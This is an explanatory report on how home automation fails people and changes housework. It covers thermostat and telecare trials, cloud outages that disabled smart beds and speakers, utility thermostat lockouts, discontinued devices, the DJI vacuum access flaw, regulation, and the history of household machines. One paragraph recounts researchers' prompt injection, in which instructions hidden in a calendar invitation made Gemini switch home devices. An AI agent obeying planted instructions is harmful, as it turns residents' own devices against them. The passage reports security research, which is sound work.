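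Residents rarely intervened. They overrode the thermostat during the expensive hours on about 5% of summer days, and on slightly more than 6% of days when it was hotter than 27 degrees outside. An override cancelled the feature's effect on the target temperature while it lasted, but overrides were too rare to change the overall saving much. Of 1,151 households enrolled in Eco+, 100 turned the price feature off when they signed up by setting the scale to 1, and only 76 more had done so by late January.

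### Overrides and the complacent resident

The Californians' 1.7 overrides a day and the Canadians' 5% of days can't be compared directly, because the two trials counted different things. Brandon and colleagues counted every temporary change, day and night, for heating and cooling. Blonz and colleagues counted only changes that made the house cooler, and only during six hours of the day. They also left out days when a manual setting was already in force at ten in the morning. Before the trial, such settings had been in force for an average of about 20 minutes in every hour. The 5% figure therefore greatly understates how often the Canadian households took charge of the temperature, and some may have largely ignored their timetables.

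Utilities can also adjust thermostats remotely when electricity is short, usually in return for a payment to the customer. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 report in which up to 30% of participating households overrode these adjustments, even though doing so can mean losing the payment. Discomfort is a leading reason, but people also want to choose when to do things at home, control their spending, or make their own decisions.

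The 30% is a share of households, not of days, so it may be closer to the Canadian figure than it looks. A household with a 5% chance of overriding the thermostat each day has about a 30% chance of doing so at least once in seven days (1 − 0.95⁷). The 30% is also the top of a range, and typical programmes may see fewer overrides.

Many people never give a company this permission. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of households in a large set of Ecobee data had joined Eco+. Nearly half of those who joined let the software heat or cool the house by about 2 degrees extra in advance, then let the temperature drift by about 1 degree to save energy. The study interprets this as a sign that people are willing to be flexible. Some probably are, but others may have accepted whatever the app suggested. In the Canadian trial, 72% of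 households had the same setting in January as on the day they signed up, and nobody asked whether they were content with it or had forgotten it.

In the trials, people who adjusted their heating every day were responding to discomfort rather than checking equipment, so they may be more like the family that ignored its boiler's pressure gauge from autumn to January than they seem. In the Canadian data, the gap between the actual and preferred temperature rose sharply in the minutes before an override, and some residents had just come home to a hot house.

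Neither trial tested whether residents would notice a silent fault, but something similar happened by accident in Ontario. Of the 1,068 invited households that joined Eco+, 701 didn't have the price feature running, probably because most had skipped the questions about their electricity supplier and price plan or didn't know the answers. More than 90% of households in the province pay time-varying prices, so most of the 701 could have used the feature. Some may well have believed their thermostat was avoiding the expensive hours, and nothing prompted them to check because the house felt the same as before.

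A proper test would introduce a harmless fault that residents couldn't feel, such as a thermostat that stops following electricity prices, and measure how long they took to find it. Laboratory experiments suggest that many would take a long time. Even people who turn the temperature down within minutes on a hot afternoon might be complacent about faults in the equipment that controls it.

A low override rate doesn't prove that people are satisfied either. They may be comfortable, but they may also be out, unaware that they can change the setting, or unable to change it, as some American customers were when their utility locked their thermostats on a hot day.

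### Alarms and sensors for people who need care

A thermostat trial can measure bills and comfort, but losing control of the temperature for an afternoon rarely has a major effect on anyone's life. More is at stake for people who need help to live at home. Telecare equipment detects problems such as a fall or a gas leak and alerts someone who can help. Its supporters hope it will let people live at home for longer and with less help.

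England's Whole Systems Demonstrator trial tested telecare on 2,600 people with social care needs in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013) report the 12-month results in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*. The trial randomly assigned whole doctors' practices to either telecare or usual services. The telecare group received a base unit, a pendant alarm and an average of about four other devices, such as bed sensors, fall detectors and smoke alarms. Staff at a monitoring centre responded to alerts day and night. The control group's usual services could also include a pendant alarm.

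The table shows the results for the 2,426 people whose care records the researchers could use.

| Over 12 months | Usual care | Telecare |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 49.2% | 46.8% |
| Emergency admissions per person | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Admissions for falls per person | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Died | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Moved permanently into a care home | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Weeks with paid care at home, per person | 15.4 | 15.4 |

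None of these differences was statistically significant. The share of people admitted to hospital differed significantly in only one of the researchers' three analyses. Allowing for chance, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of nearly 2.

A fall detector reacts only after someone has fallen, so it isn't surprising that admissions for falls didn't drop. It may bring help sooner, which matters a great deal to the person on the floor, but the ambulance may still take them to hospital. Steventon and colleagues also point out that telecare could reveal unnoticed needs and so lead people to use more services.

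The trial provides little evidence on whether telecare keeps people out of care homes. So few people in either group moved into one that the trial could have missed a 43% cut in the odds or a 59% rise. The figures for care at home are also incomplete, because the researchers counted the weeks in which people received care, not the hours. If telecare had replaced one of a person's two daily visits, the number of weeks would have stayed the same.

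*The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being* (Hirani, Beynon and colleagues, 2014) analysed questionnaires from 873 people in the same trial. The telecare group averaged about 3 points higher on a scale of mental health (43.7 against 40.5). The researchers call this a small effect, and the true difference could be anywhere from about half a point to five and a half points. Telecare had no significant effect on anxiety, although reassurance is one of the main reasons for offering it. The researchers suggest that knowing help would come might have reassured people, while the equipment also reminded them that they were frail.

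The mental health result needs some caution. It was the only one of six measures on which the groups differed significantly, and participants knew whether they had telecare. Of those who joined the questionnaire study, only 45% replied at four months and 64% at a year.

Hirani and colleagues list "accelerated functional deskilling" among the worries people may have about telecare, but the trial didn't test anyone's ability to wash, dress or cook. Participants answered questionnaires about their general health and what they felt capable of in their lives, and neither measure differed significantly between the groups.

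A later trial studied people more likely to need a care home. *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* followed 495 people with dementia. Half could have any devices an assessment suggested, along with services to respond to alerts. The other half could have only basic devices, such as a pendant alarm, a key safe and a smoke alarm without remote monitoring. People with the full package entered care at a 24% lower rate, but the two groups had differed somewhat in their ability to manage daily activities when the trial began. After the researchers adjusted for this, the rate was 16% lower, and the true effect could be anywhere between a 37% lower rate and a 12% higher one. People with the full package reported a slightly worse quality of life over the two years.

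*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being*, which covers the first six months of the same trial, reports that family carers of people with the full package were not noticeably less burdened, anxious or depressed than the other carers.

These trials tested sensors and alarms, most of them simple by today's standards. A home agent could also remind someone with dementia to eat, or ask whether they had meant to leave the cooker on. That might help more people stay in their own homes, but no trial has yet shown that it does. The trials give reason to doubt that adding more sensors is enough to achieve this.

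### When help comes too readily

Help can make people more dependent even when nobody intends it. The psychologist Margret Baltes spent years observing older people and their carers, mostly in nursing homes, and summarized the work in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996). Her team found that staff usually gave residents attention and more help when they accepted help with washing or dressing, but mostly ignored them when they managed by themselves. Baltes argued that residents had partly learned to be dependent because it was a reliable way to get company.

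Staff may also have given more attention to the residents who most needed it, so observation alone can't show how much of the dependence the staff caused. Baltes didn't regard all dependence as harmful. Someone who accepts help with dressing may have more energy left for a walk or a visit from a friend.

Telecare mostly avoids this problem because it does nothing until there is an emergency, so the trials do not test Baltes's concern. A trial of a home agent that opened the blinds, made the coffee and ordered the shopping would test it better. Staff are sometimes too busy to help, which leaves residents to manage alone, but an agent would always be available and could do a task before the person had a chance to try.

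In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the related idea that people do better when they have choices and responsibilities. Their experiment involved 91 residents on two floors of an American nursing home. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk that stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. These residents chose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for making residents happy. Those residents were given a plant that the nurses watered and were told which night they would see the film.

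Three weeks later, nurses' ratings showed overall improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second. In a follow-up after 18 months, Rodin and Langer reported that 7 of 47 residents in the first group had died, and 13 of 44 in the second. This result made the study famous, but they later published a correction because they had miscalculated its statistical significance. After the correction, the difference fell short of the usual standard for significance. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from a death rate 32 percentage points lower in the first group to one 2 points higher.

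Even that range is too narrow, because the researchers randomly assigned the talks to only two floors. If one floor had better nurses or an outbreak of flu, its residents would have done better or worse whatever the administrator said. The English telecare trial also randomized groups rather than individuals, but it had 217 doctors' practices, so differences between them would largely average out.

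Designers of home agents can still draw useful ideas from the experiment. Residents made small choices they could manage, while staff still did the heavy work. An agent could likewise carry out a task and leave the decision to the person, for example by asking when to close the blinds. It should also be easy to tell the agent to leave some jobs alone. In the nursing home, watering the plants was part of what seemed to do people good, even though it is an obvious job to automate.

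### Depending on a device or on a person

People who can't do something by themselves already depend on someone else, so a device may replace one kind of dependence with another. Suppose a man can't reach his bedroom window and has to wait for his daughter to open it on her daily visit. With a motor and a voice command, he can open it whenever he likes. He now depends on the motor, but he has more control over his room and needs to ask for fewer favours.

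How much safer the motor makes him depends on whether his daughter keeps visiting. Suppose she can't come one day in 50, and the motor fails equally often. With only one of them, he can't open the window about seven days a year. With both, he is stuck only when they fail on the same day, which happens one day in 2,500, or about once in seven years, if the failures are unrelated. If she stops visiting because the motor seems to be enough, he is back to about seven days a year. A storm that cuts the power and blocks the road would remove both kinds of help at once.

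The same calculation applies to paid care, where a council could save money by installing equipment and cancelling visits. The English trial found no sign of this in the number of weeks of care people received, but it couldn't detect shorter or fewer visits within a week. It also found no sign that people with telecare needed their paid carers less.

Alarms are the clearest example of a device that makes people safer without making them less dependent on others. When a fall detector went off in the trial, staff at the monitoring centre tried to speak to the person, then contacted a carer or the emergency services if necessary. The person still needed someone to come and lift them, and also needed the sensor, the phone line and the monitoring centre to work. An alarm is usually still worth having, because without one the person might lie on the floor until morning.

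Digital housekeeping can also keep people dependent on a helper. If a woman's son has to visit whenever her automatic lights stop working, she may depend on him as much as before, and now for something she used to do herself with a switch. The lights make her more independent only if they reduce the total amount of help she needs.

People also get company from those who help them. Steventon and colleagues note that replacing face-to-face care would be a concern if the person is isolated. A device that takes over the chores could give a carer more time to talk, or remove the only reason for the visit. Rachel, the disabled woman in the Australian study, wanted fewer carers in her home. A lonelier person with the same disability might want more, so the person receiving care should decide whether visits are cut when the equipment is installed.

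Before cancelling a visit, a council or family could switch the device off for a day while a carer is in the house. If the person can't manage without it and has nobody else to call, the visit is their fallback and should continue.

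## Reported failures, withdrawn support and intrusions

Real failures come without warning, sometimes in the middle of the night, unlike a planned test that switches off a device for a day with a carer in the house. The public learns about these failures mostly from news stories, forum complaints and the companies' own accounts.

One such report is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a detailed one also shows how it happened, so people can check other homes for the same weakness. But case reports can't show how common a failure is, because they leave out the homes that had no trouble and the faults that nobody wrote about. People are also more likely to write about a bed that overheats than a lamp that doesn't respond.

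Websites that track outages don't solve this problem. On 23 November 2026, Outage.Report's *Is Amazon Alexa down?* listed no incidents in the previous 12 months, although the press had covered an Alexa outage in July. Trackers also contradict one another. International Business Times' *Blink Security Down?* (2026) describes an evening in August when DownDetector, which collects users' complaints, showed problems with Amazon's Blink cameras while other trackers showed them working.

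### Beds that lost their server

The best-documented failure began at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong at its data centres in Northern Virginia on 20 October 2025. Other computers find DynamoDB, one of AWS's main databases, through an entry in the internet's address system. To keep that entry up to date, one program draws up lists of addresses and three independent copies of a second program apply them.

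That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, another copy had already applied a much newer one. The slow copy replaced the new list with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up of outdated lists, which left the entry blank. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

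The database became unreachable at 2:48 a.m. US Eastern time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 5:25, but the interruption had disrupted other systems. The one that manages AWS's physical servers had such a large backlog that it could no longer make progress. Engineers had to take over without an established procedure for reviving it, which is the kind of takeover Bainbridge warned about in 1983. AWS puts the end of the event at 5:20 that afternoon.

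Eight Sleep sells mattress covers called Pods that heat or cool a bed to between about 13 and 43 degrees Celsius, and a motorised base that raises the sleeper's head or legs. The Pods relied on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that during the outage some beds kept blasting heat, others were stuck in an upright position, and one woman pulled the plug out of the wall.

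According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the beds reportedly stayed at their previous settings. That could explain much of the overheating. Eight Sleep's Autopilot software normally changes the temperature during the night, so a bed that was warm at bedtime may have become unbearable when the software didn't turn it down. The unchanged settings don't explain the flashing lights and unexpected alarms that Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* also mentions. All the beds were working again by Monday evening. The database entry is based on three reports, including an apology by the company's chief executive, and none gives the number of beds affected.

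The Pod has buttons for changing the temperature without a phone, but they didn't help during the outage because the adjustments work only with an internet connection, as *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* explains. An owner could easily have mistaken the buttons for a manual fallback, since they worked on ordinary nights. Unplugging the Pod would stop the heat, but it wouldn't lower a raised bed.

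Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). It lets the phone app connect to the bed over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a fuller version called Backup Mode, which handles a failure of the company's servers differently from a failure of the household's Wi-Fi.

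| | Servers fail | Home Wi-Fi fails |
|---|---|---|
| What starts Backup Mode | Eight Sleep's staff turn it on | It starts by itself after 5 minutes |
| Temperature | Resident sets it in the app | Resident sets it in the app |
| Motorised base | Goes flat only | Goes to any position |
| Alarms already set | Resident can stop or snooze them | Resident can stop or snooze them |
| New alarms, bedtime schedule, Autopilot | Don't work | Don't work |

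This is an improvement, because someone who wakes up too hot can now cool the bed. But they need a charged phone with the app, and during a server failure they also need the company's staff to notice and turn the mode on. If Eight Sleep went out of business, there would be no staff to do this. Switching off the router for five minutes might then work, since the bed can't detect why its Wi-Fi is down.

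The same outage affected doorbells and cameras from Ring, which Amazon owns. Pingoru's *Ring incident* (2025), a copy of Ring's own status record, lists the outage as lasting 12 hours and 26 minutes and calls it "minor", although it covered doorbells, indoor and outdoor cameras and stored video. If that was Ring's only failure of the year, the service worked 99.86% of the time. Such a percentage is a poor measure of how much a failure matters to a household, because it doesn't show how the lost time was distributed. Spread evenly over the year, the lost time would come to about two minutes a day, which few people would have noticed, but this outage lasted from breakfast until evening.

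### Two outages in the summer of 2026

Alexa began failing at about 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026. Younker (2026), in *Amazon Alexa was down*, reports over 2,000 complaints on DownDetector and delays in Alexa's announcements that someone had rung a Ring doorbell. A late announcement is harder to recognise as a fault than a speaker that doesn't respond. Until it comes, residents may assume that nobody is at the door, and the visitor may leave before they hear it.

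Google's outage began late on 17 August and lasted about 12 hours for some customers. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*, says that speakers and displays failed to respond to voice commands, but that the phone app could still control them. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* adds that routines failed and some screens stayed white. Although their equipment wasn't broken, people restarted their speakers and routers, and some factory-reset their devices, often to no effect.

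Hindustan Times' *Why is Google Home not working?* (2026) reported just over 200 complaints on DownDetector early in the Google outage, a tenth of the Alexa figure. The lower count doesn't mean the outage was smaller, because the Alexa failure came in the middle of the American day and Google's came when many of its customers were going to bed. People who are asleep don't complain when a routine fails to run, and they may never find out that it did.

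Google apologised and said it had resolved the problem, but at the time it hadn't explained the cause in detail, so its customers had to rely on its assurance. AWS published the sequence of errors and listed the changes it was making, so outsiders can judge whether those changes deal with the cause.

Smaller failures that year also tended to block one way of operating a device and leave another working. *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats* (McNeal, 2026) describes people who could change the heating in the app but not by voice. For several days in August, some Google speakers ignored requests for an alarm at a time such as 8:30. According to *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (Keverenge, 2026), some of these people could still set one for an exact hour, and others succeeded by asking for an alarm first and then giving the time. In November,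 *Live View 'breaks' for older Nest Doorbell users* (Diaz, 2026) reported that owners of older Nest doorbells couldn't see live video. A household with two independent ways to operate each device would have had little trouble with most of these faults.

Home agents add another server that has to be working. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes a Google Cloud Gemini outage and several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August. If a family runs its Google home through Claude and each company's service is down for nine hours a year, the agent is unavailable for 18 hours if the outages never overlap and nine if they always do. In the second case, the family also can't switch to Google's own assistant when Claude is down. Such overlaps are more likely when many companies rent computers from the same supplier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the largest supplier's share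 of the market at 41%.

### A utility locks the thermostats

Xcel Energy, an electricity company, took control of thermostats in Colorado on 30 August 2022, not because of any fault in the equipment but because it was short of power on a hot day. About 22,000 households had joined a programme that let Xcel adjust their air conditioning in return for $100 on joining and $25 a year. They could normally override the adjustments. That afternoon, the television station Denver7 reported, their thermostats displayed a notice of an energy emergency and couldn't be turned down. Xcel said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers hadn't been able to override the adjustments.

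The customers had agreed to the terms, although many probably hadn't expected this. Xcel also had a reasonable argument. If a grid runs short of power, the alternative may be to cut off whole districts, and people then lose their lights and fridges as well as their air conditioning. Most people lose less from a warm house for an afternoon, but the heat can be dangerous for someone who is old or ill.

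Xcel could have got the same saving without a lock by enrolling more households. If three in ten had overridden the adjustment, it would have needed about 31,400 households instead of 22,000 (22,000 ÷ 0.7). That would have cost about $235,000 more a year in payments, plus the joining bonus. The decision would have stayed with the people who knew whether anyone in the house was unwell.

### When a maker withdraws support

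A utility's lock ends when the emergency does, but a maker that shuts down a server usually does so for good. How much the owner loses then depends on what the device can do without the server.

| Product | What the company did | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub, $299 | Nest, which had bought Revolv, shut down the service in May 2016 | Nothing |
| Insteon lights and switches | The company turned off its servers in April 2022 without warning | Wall switches and links stored in the devices |
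| Nest thermostats from 2011 and 2012 | Google ended app and remote control on 25 October 2025 | The dial and the stored timetable |
| Belkin Wemo plugs and switches | Belkin closed the app and cloud service for most models on 31 January 2026 | Buttons, and models already set up with Apple's home system |

Revolv's hubs stopped working entirely because they could do nothing without the server. Nest offered refunds after public complaints, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, closed an inquiry without taking action. Some Insteon customers kept their homes running with Home Assistant, the free program that the power-cut researchers used, and in June 2022 a group of customers bought the company and restarted the servers. Few products have customers with the money and skill to restore service themselves.

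Makers have some good reasons to stop supporting old devices. Maintaining servers and security updates for a shrinking number of them costs money. An online device that no longer gets security updates also puts its owner at risk, so disconnecting it can be safer. These reasons justify ending remote control, but not building a device that stops working altogether without it.

When a device stops responding, its owner can't always tell whether it has a fault or the company has withdrawn support, and is in much the same position either way. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Los Amazon Echo de primera generación fallan en masa* (2026) reported complaints that first-generation Echo speakers had stopped responding and that Amazon was offering only discounts on newer ones. The complaints came from Reddit users, so they don't show how many speakers failed or why.

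A buyer could plan for this if makers said how long they would support a product. In November 2024 FTC staff published a survey of 184 connected products, including door locks, security cameras and hearing aids. For nearly 89% of them, the maker's product page didn't say how long software updates would continue. Some of those makers may have given a date elsewhere or supported their products for many years without promising to.

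Even with long support periods, a house with many devices takes a lot of work to maintain. If a family owns 20 connected products, bought at different times, and each gets eight years of support, an average of 2.5 lose it every year (20 ÷ 8). With five years of support, an average of four do. Each time, someone has to notice, decide whether the device is still safe and perhaps replace it. The family may also have to rebuild any routines that used it.

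### One key for 7,000 vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, found that he could see into thousands of strangers' homes through their robot vacuums. He had only wanted to steer his own new vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and obtained the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which let him watch live video, turn on microphones and put together floor plans.

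The weakness was a missing permission check. When someone asks to see a vacuum's camera, the server should check that the person's token is genuine and that it belongs to the vacuum's owner. DJI's servers apparently made only the first check, so a genuine token for one vacuum would also give access to other people's cameras.

Azdoufal reported the flaw, and OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* says DJI issued a fix. Someone else may have found the flaw before he did. The case also doesn't show how often such flaws occur, since people rarely hear about the ones that nobody finds or that a finder keeps secret.

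The owners could have done very little to protect themselves. A stronger password wouldn't have helped, because Azdoufal didn't need their passwords. Nor were the owners complacent, since even one who checked the vacuum every day would probably have seen nothing wrong. Their only protections were physical, such as covering the camera or unplugging the vacuum, and a robot that steers by camera may not clean well with the lens covered.

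Lichtenberg warns that AI coding tools make it easier for people with little technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws. The same tools can help makers test their own servers, and a missing ownership check is fairly simple to test for. The danger is greatest for products whose makers no longer check for flaws.

An intruder can also use a home agent to control devices even when every permission check works. In 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions for Google's Gemini in a calendar invitation. When the resident of a flat in Tel Aviv asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini turned off lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler. The agent was allowed to operate all of those devices, so it would have passed an identity check. Google added defences after the researchers reported the attack and before they published it.

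### What keeps a house working

The most useful protection against outages and withdrawn support is local processing, in which a computer in the home decides what to do and sends the command. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What happens to your smart home when the internet goes down?*, notes that many devices keep basic or physical controls without the internet, depending on how they connect and whether they can process commands locally. Local processing would have let the beds' buttons work, and it would have limited the effects of the DJI flaw if the vacuum had kept its video in the house.

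A local hub has drawbacks. Someone in the home has to maintain it, install its updates and replace it when it breaks, which makes the household more dependent on whoever does the digital housekeeping. Residents still need a connection from outside to check the door from work. A local model may also be less capable than one on a company's servers, although the test with staged power cuts suggests that a small model can do well at getting devices running again.

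The Matter standard for local connections solves part of the problem. A lamp that uses it can take commands from several makers' systems, so if one company closes its service, the owner can move the lamp to another. But someone who could operate a Matter lamp only by speaking to a Nest speaker could not have used the lamp during Google's outage, because the speaker needed Google's servers. Some functions, such as a bed maker's sleep tracking, also exist only in the maker's app.

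A manual fallback protects against more kinds of failure than anything else, provided it doesn't go through the same software, as the Pod's buttons did. Fallbacks that meet this condition include an ordinary wall switch that cuts the power to a lamp, a heating control on the boiler itself, and a door key that isn't locked inside the house.

Households can find out what still works without a connection by unplugging the router for an evening and trying everything that matters. This test doesn't cover server failures. As the two versions of Backup Mode illustrate, a device may switch to local control when it loses Wi-Fi but keep waiting for a response when the Wi-Fi works and the server doesn't. Residents can't easily simulate a server failure, so makers should test how their devices handle one and publish the results, as they do for energy use.

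### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws now deal with connected products, but most of them concern security or data. Few deal with whether a product keeps working.

| Rule | In force now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Since 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Its rules on secure design and support start on 11 December 2027 |
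| EU radio equipment rules | Since August 2025, new wireless products that connect to the internet must protect networks and personal data | How long support lasts |
| EU Data Act | Since 12 September 2025, users can get the data their devices produce and have it sent to another company | Any right to operate the device or keep its server running |
| British product security rules | Since 29 April 2024, makers must publish a minimum period for security updates and may not use common default passwords | Any minimum length for that period |
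| United States | California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020, and the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices | A general federal minimum for support |

The Cyber Resilience Act will make the biggest difference once it applies in full. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time, and tell buyers the month and year support ends. They will also have to protect a product's essential functions against incidents. That could arguably require a bed maker to provide buttons that work during an outage, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how far the duty goes. Most products sold before December 2027 will not have to meet these requirements, and a thermostat bought this winter may still be in use in 2040.

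The reporting duty that already applies would probably not have covered the DJI flaw, because it concerns flaws that someone has exploited with bad intentions, and Azdoufal reported the one he found. The radio equipment rules, which include a legal duty to protect data, had been in force for six months by then, but the server still didn't check who owned a vacuum.

None of these laws would have kept the Revolv hub working, because a maker can supply every security update it promised and still close the server that makes the product useful. European and British sales law may entitle some buyers to a repair or refund if a product stops working sooner than they could reasonably expect, but each buyer usually has to claim individually from the shop. New EU liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim under them for injury, damaged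 property and lost data, but not for discomfort alone, such as a night in an overheated bed. A family whose pipes burst because of faulty heating software might have a claim.

The Data Act could make it easier to leave a company, since a family could take its heating records to a new supplier. Makers must also design products sold since 12 September 2026 so that the data is easy to get at. But a household can't use the Act to have a maker send its data to Google or Amazon, because it excludes the largest platforms. This exclusion limits those companies' power, but it also rules out their assistants, which many families already have. To control the heating, the new supplier also needs a way to send commands, which the maker can still refuse to provide.

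In the United States, makers' disclosure of how long a product will get updates remains largely voluntary. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission created the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label that was meant to give shoppers this information. The company chosen to run it withdrew in December 2025. FTC staff have suggested that makers who give a written warranty but hide the length of software support may be breaking existing warranty law, but it would take a court case to test this view.

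Utility lockouts fall outside nearly all of this, because the customer has agreed to them. A household in Colorado has to rely on the contract it signed and whatever the state's utility regulator requires of Xcel. Before taking the $100, a family with a baby or a sick grandparent should find out whether the company can disable the override, and whether anyone at home could still switch on a fan.

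## What full automation of the home would do to society

The effects of home automation depend partly on how many households adopt it. If one family hands its cleaning, shopping and heating to machines, a neighbour can still help when the machines fail, and the cleaner the family no longer employs can look for work in other homes. If most families do the same, neighbours are less likely to be able to help, and the cleaner is less likely to find work. No society has tried this, so the evidence comes from earlier household machines, from forecasts, and from the few robots now working in homes.

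### What washing machines did to housework

The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a quarter in 1917 to about four-fifths by 1930, and electric irons, washing machines and vacuum cleaners followed. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) that these appliances gave middle-class housewives little free time. In a 1928 survey in Oregon, farm wives did 61 hours of housework a week, while wives in towns, who were more likely to have the new appliances, did 63.4.

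One reason is that work moved from one person to another. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, so there was one servant for every 17 households instead of one for every 11. Housewives took over the servants' work with the help of machines. Cowan leaves open whether the machines replaced the servants or the shortage of servants created a market for the machines. In a later book, Cowan (1985) argues that household machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done.

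Standards of cleanliness also rose as washing became easier. According to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, people changed their shirts, sheets and underwear more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The weekly time spent on laundry rose slightly, from 5.8 hours in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Cars also increased the time spent shopping, because shops stopped delivering. Women went from spending less than two hours a week on the road and in stores in the 1920s to about a full working day by 1974.

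Later researchers dispute the claim that housework took as long as ever. That claim rested partly on Joann Vanek's study of published tables from diaries that American homemakers kept in the 1920s and early 1930s. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) compared the original diaries with more recent ones. They found that rural women's cooking and cleaning time had fallen over 85 years, although extra childcare and shopping offset part of the saving.

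In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, the economist Valerie Ramey (2009) linked diary studies from the whole century. The table compares her estimates for working-age adults with those in *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, whose data begin in 1965.

| Group | Period | Change in weekly hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
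| Women | 1900–1965 | −6 | Ramey |
| Women | 1965–2005 | −12 | Ramey |
| Men | 1900–2005 | +13 | Ramey |
| Women | 1965–2010 | −12.4 | *45-Year Trends* |
| Women without paid jobs | 1965–2010 | −16.6 | *45-Year Trends* |

Women's housework fell mostly after 1965, by which time many households had owned the basic machines for years. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008), a summary of Ramey's work, reports that electricity, running water and washing machines had little effect on the hours before then. It also reports that the combined hours of everyone in the household have stayed about the same since 1900, after adjusting for household size. Gershuny and Harms attribute a larger effect to technology. They explain most of the shifts in rural women's time by changed behaviour rather than by family size or paid work, but people can also change their behaviour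 for reasons unrelated to technology, such as caring less about dust.

Higher standards were partly a benefit. NBER notes that many poor families in 1900 spent little time on housework because they went without clean clothes and home-cooked meals. Washing by hand was also exhausting, so an hour of laundry was easier with a machine than with a washboard.

Older household machines did only part of a job, so a family that wanted more clean shirts needed more of someone's time. A fully automated home could wash more shirts without taking more of anyone's time. But few homes will become fully automated all at once, and while machines do only part of the work, rising standards can use up some of the time they save.

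### Ten homes get a robot vacuum cleaner

*How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, a recent study by Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, found this pattern on a small scale. It followed ten households in and around Oxford that had never had a robot vacuum cleaner. The households recorded their floor cleaning for 30 days without a robot and then for 30 days with one. The researchers interviewed them again 15 to 18 months later. The minutes in the table are calculated from the average changes reported in the study.

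| Floor cleaning per week | Before | With the robot | 15–18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| By residents | 52 minutes | 28 minutes | 36 minutes |
| By the robot | 0 | 122 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Total | 52 minutes | 150 minutes | 75 minutes |

The floors got nearly three times as much cleaning during the trial, while residents saved 24 minutes a week. By the follow-up, the saving had shrunk to 16 minutes, partly because four of the ten households had stopped using a robot.

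Even these savings are overstated, because they leave out the time spent tidying the floor beforehand and freeing the robot when it gets stuck. One person spent over two hours in one week supervising it and untangling rugs from its rollers, in a household that had previously recorded three minutes of floor cleaning a week. Another resident used the free time to clean skirting boards and dust away cobwebs, and said that the clean floors made the stairs look dirtier.

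Households used about as much electricity for floor cleaning during the trial (0.37 kilowatt-hours a week) as before it (0.38). Use rose to 0.43 at the follow-up, mainly because one household had gone back to its ordinary vacuum cleaner and used it heavily. These amounts are tiny, but the same pattern would matter more with a machine that uses more power, such as a tumble dryer. Vrain and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which people with robot vacuums spent more time on other activities, such as cooking and cleaning, and used more energy at home overall.

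The Oxford study had no comparison group, and its follow-up relied on people's memory of the past week. The study is better evidence of how a robot changes the work than of how many minutes it would save the average household.

### What experts expected

In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts how much of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated within five and ten years. Twenty-nine of the experts were from the UK and 36 from Japan (Oxford Sparks, *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*). They answered between September 2020 and June 2021, first alone and then again after seeing the group's averages and the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates. Fifty-seven changed at least one answer.

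| Task | Could be automated within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

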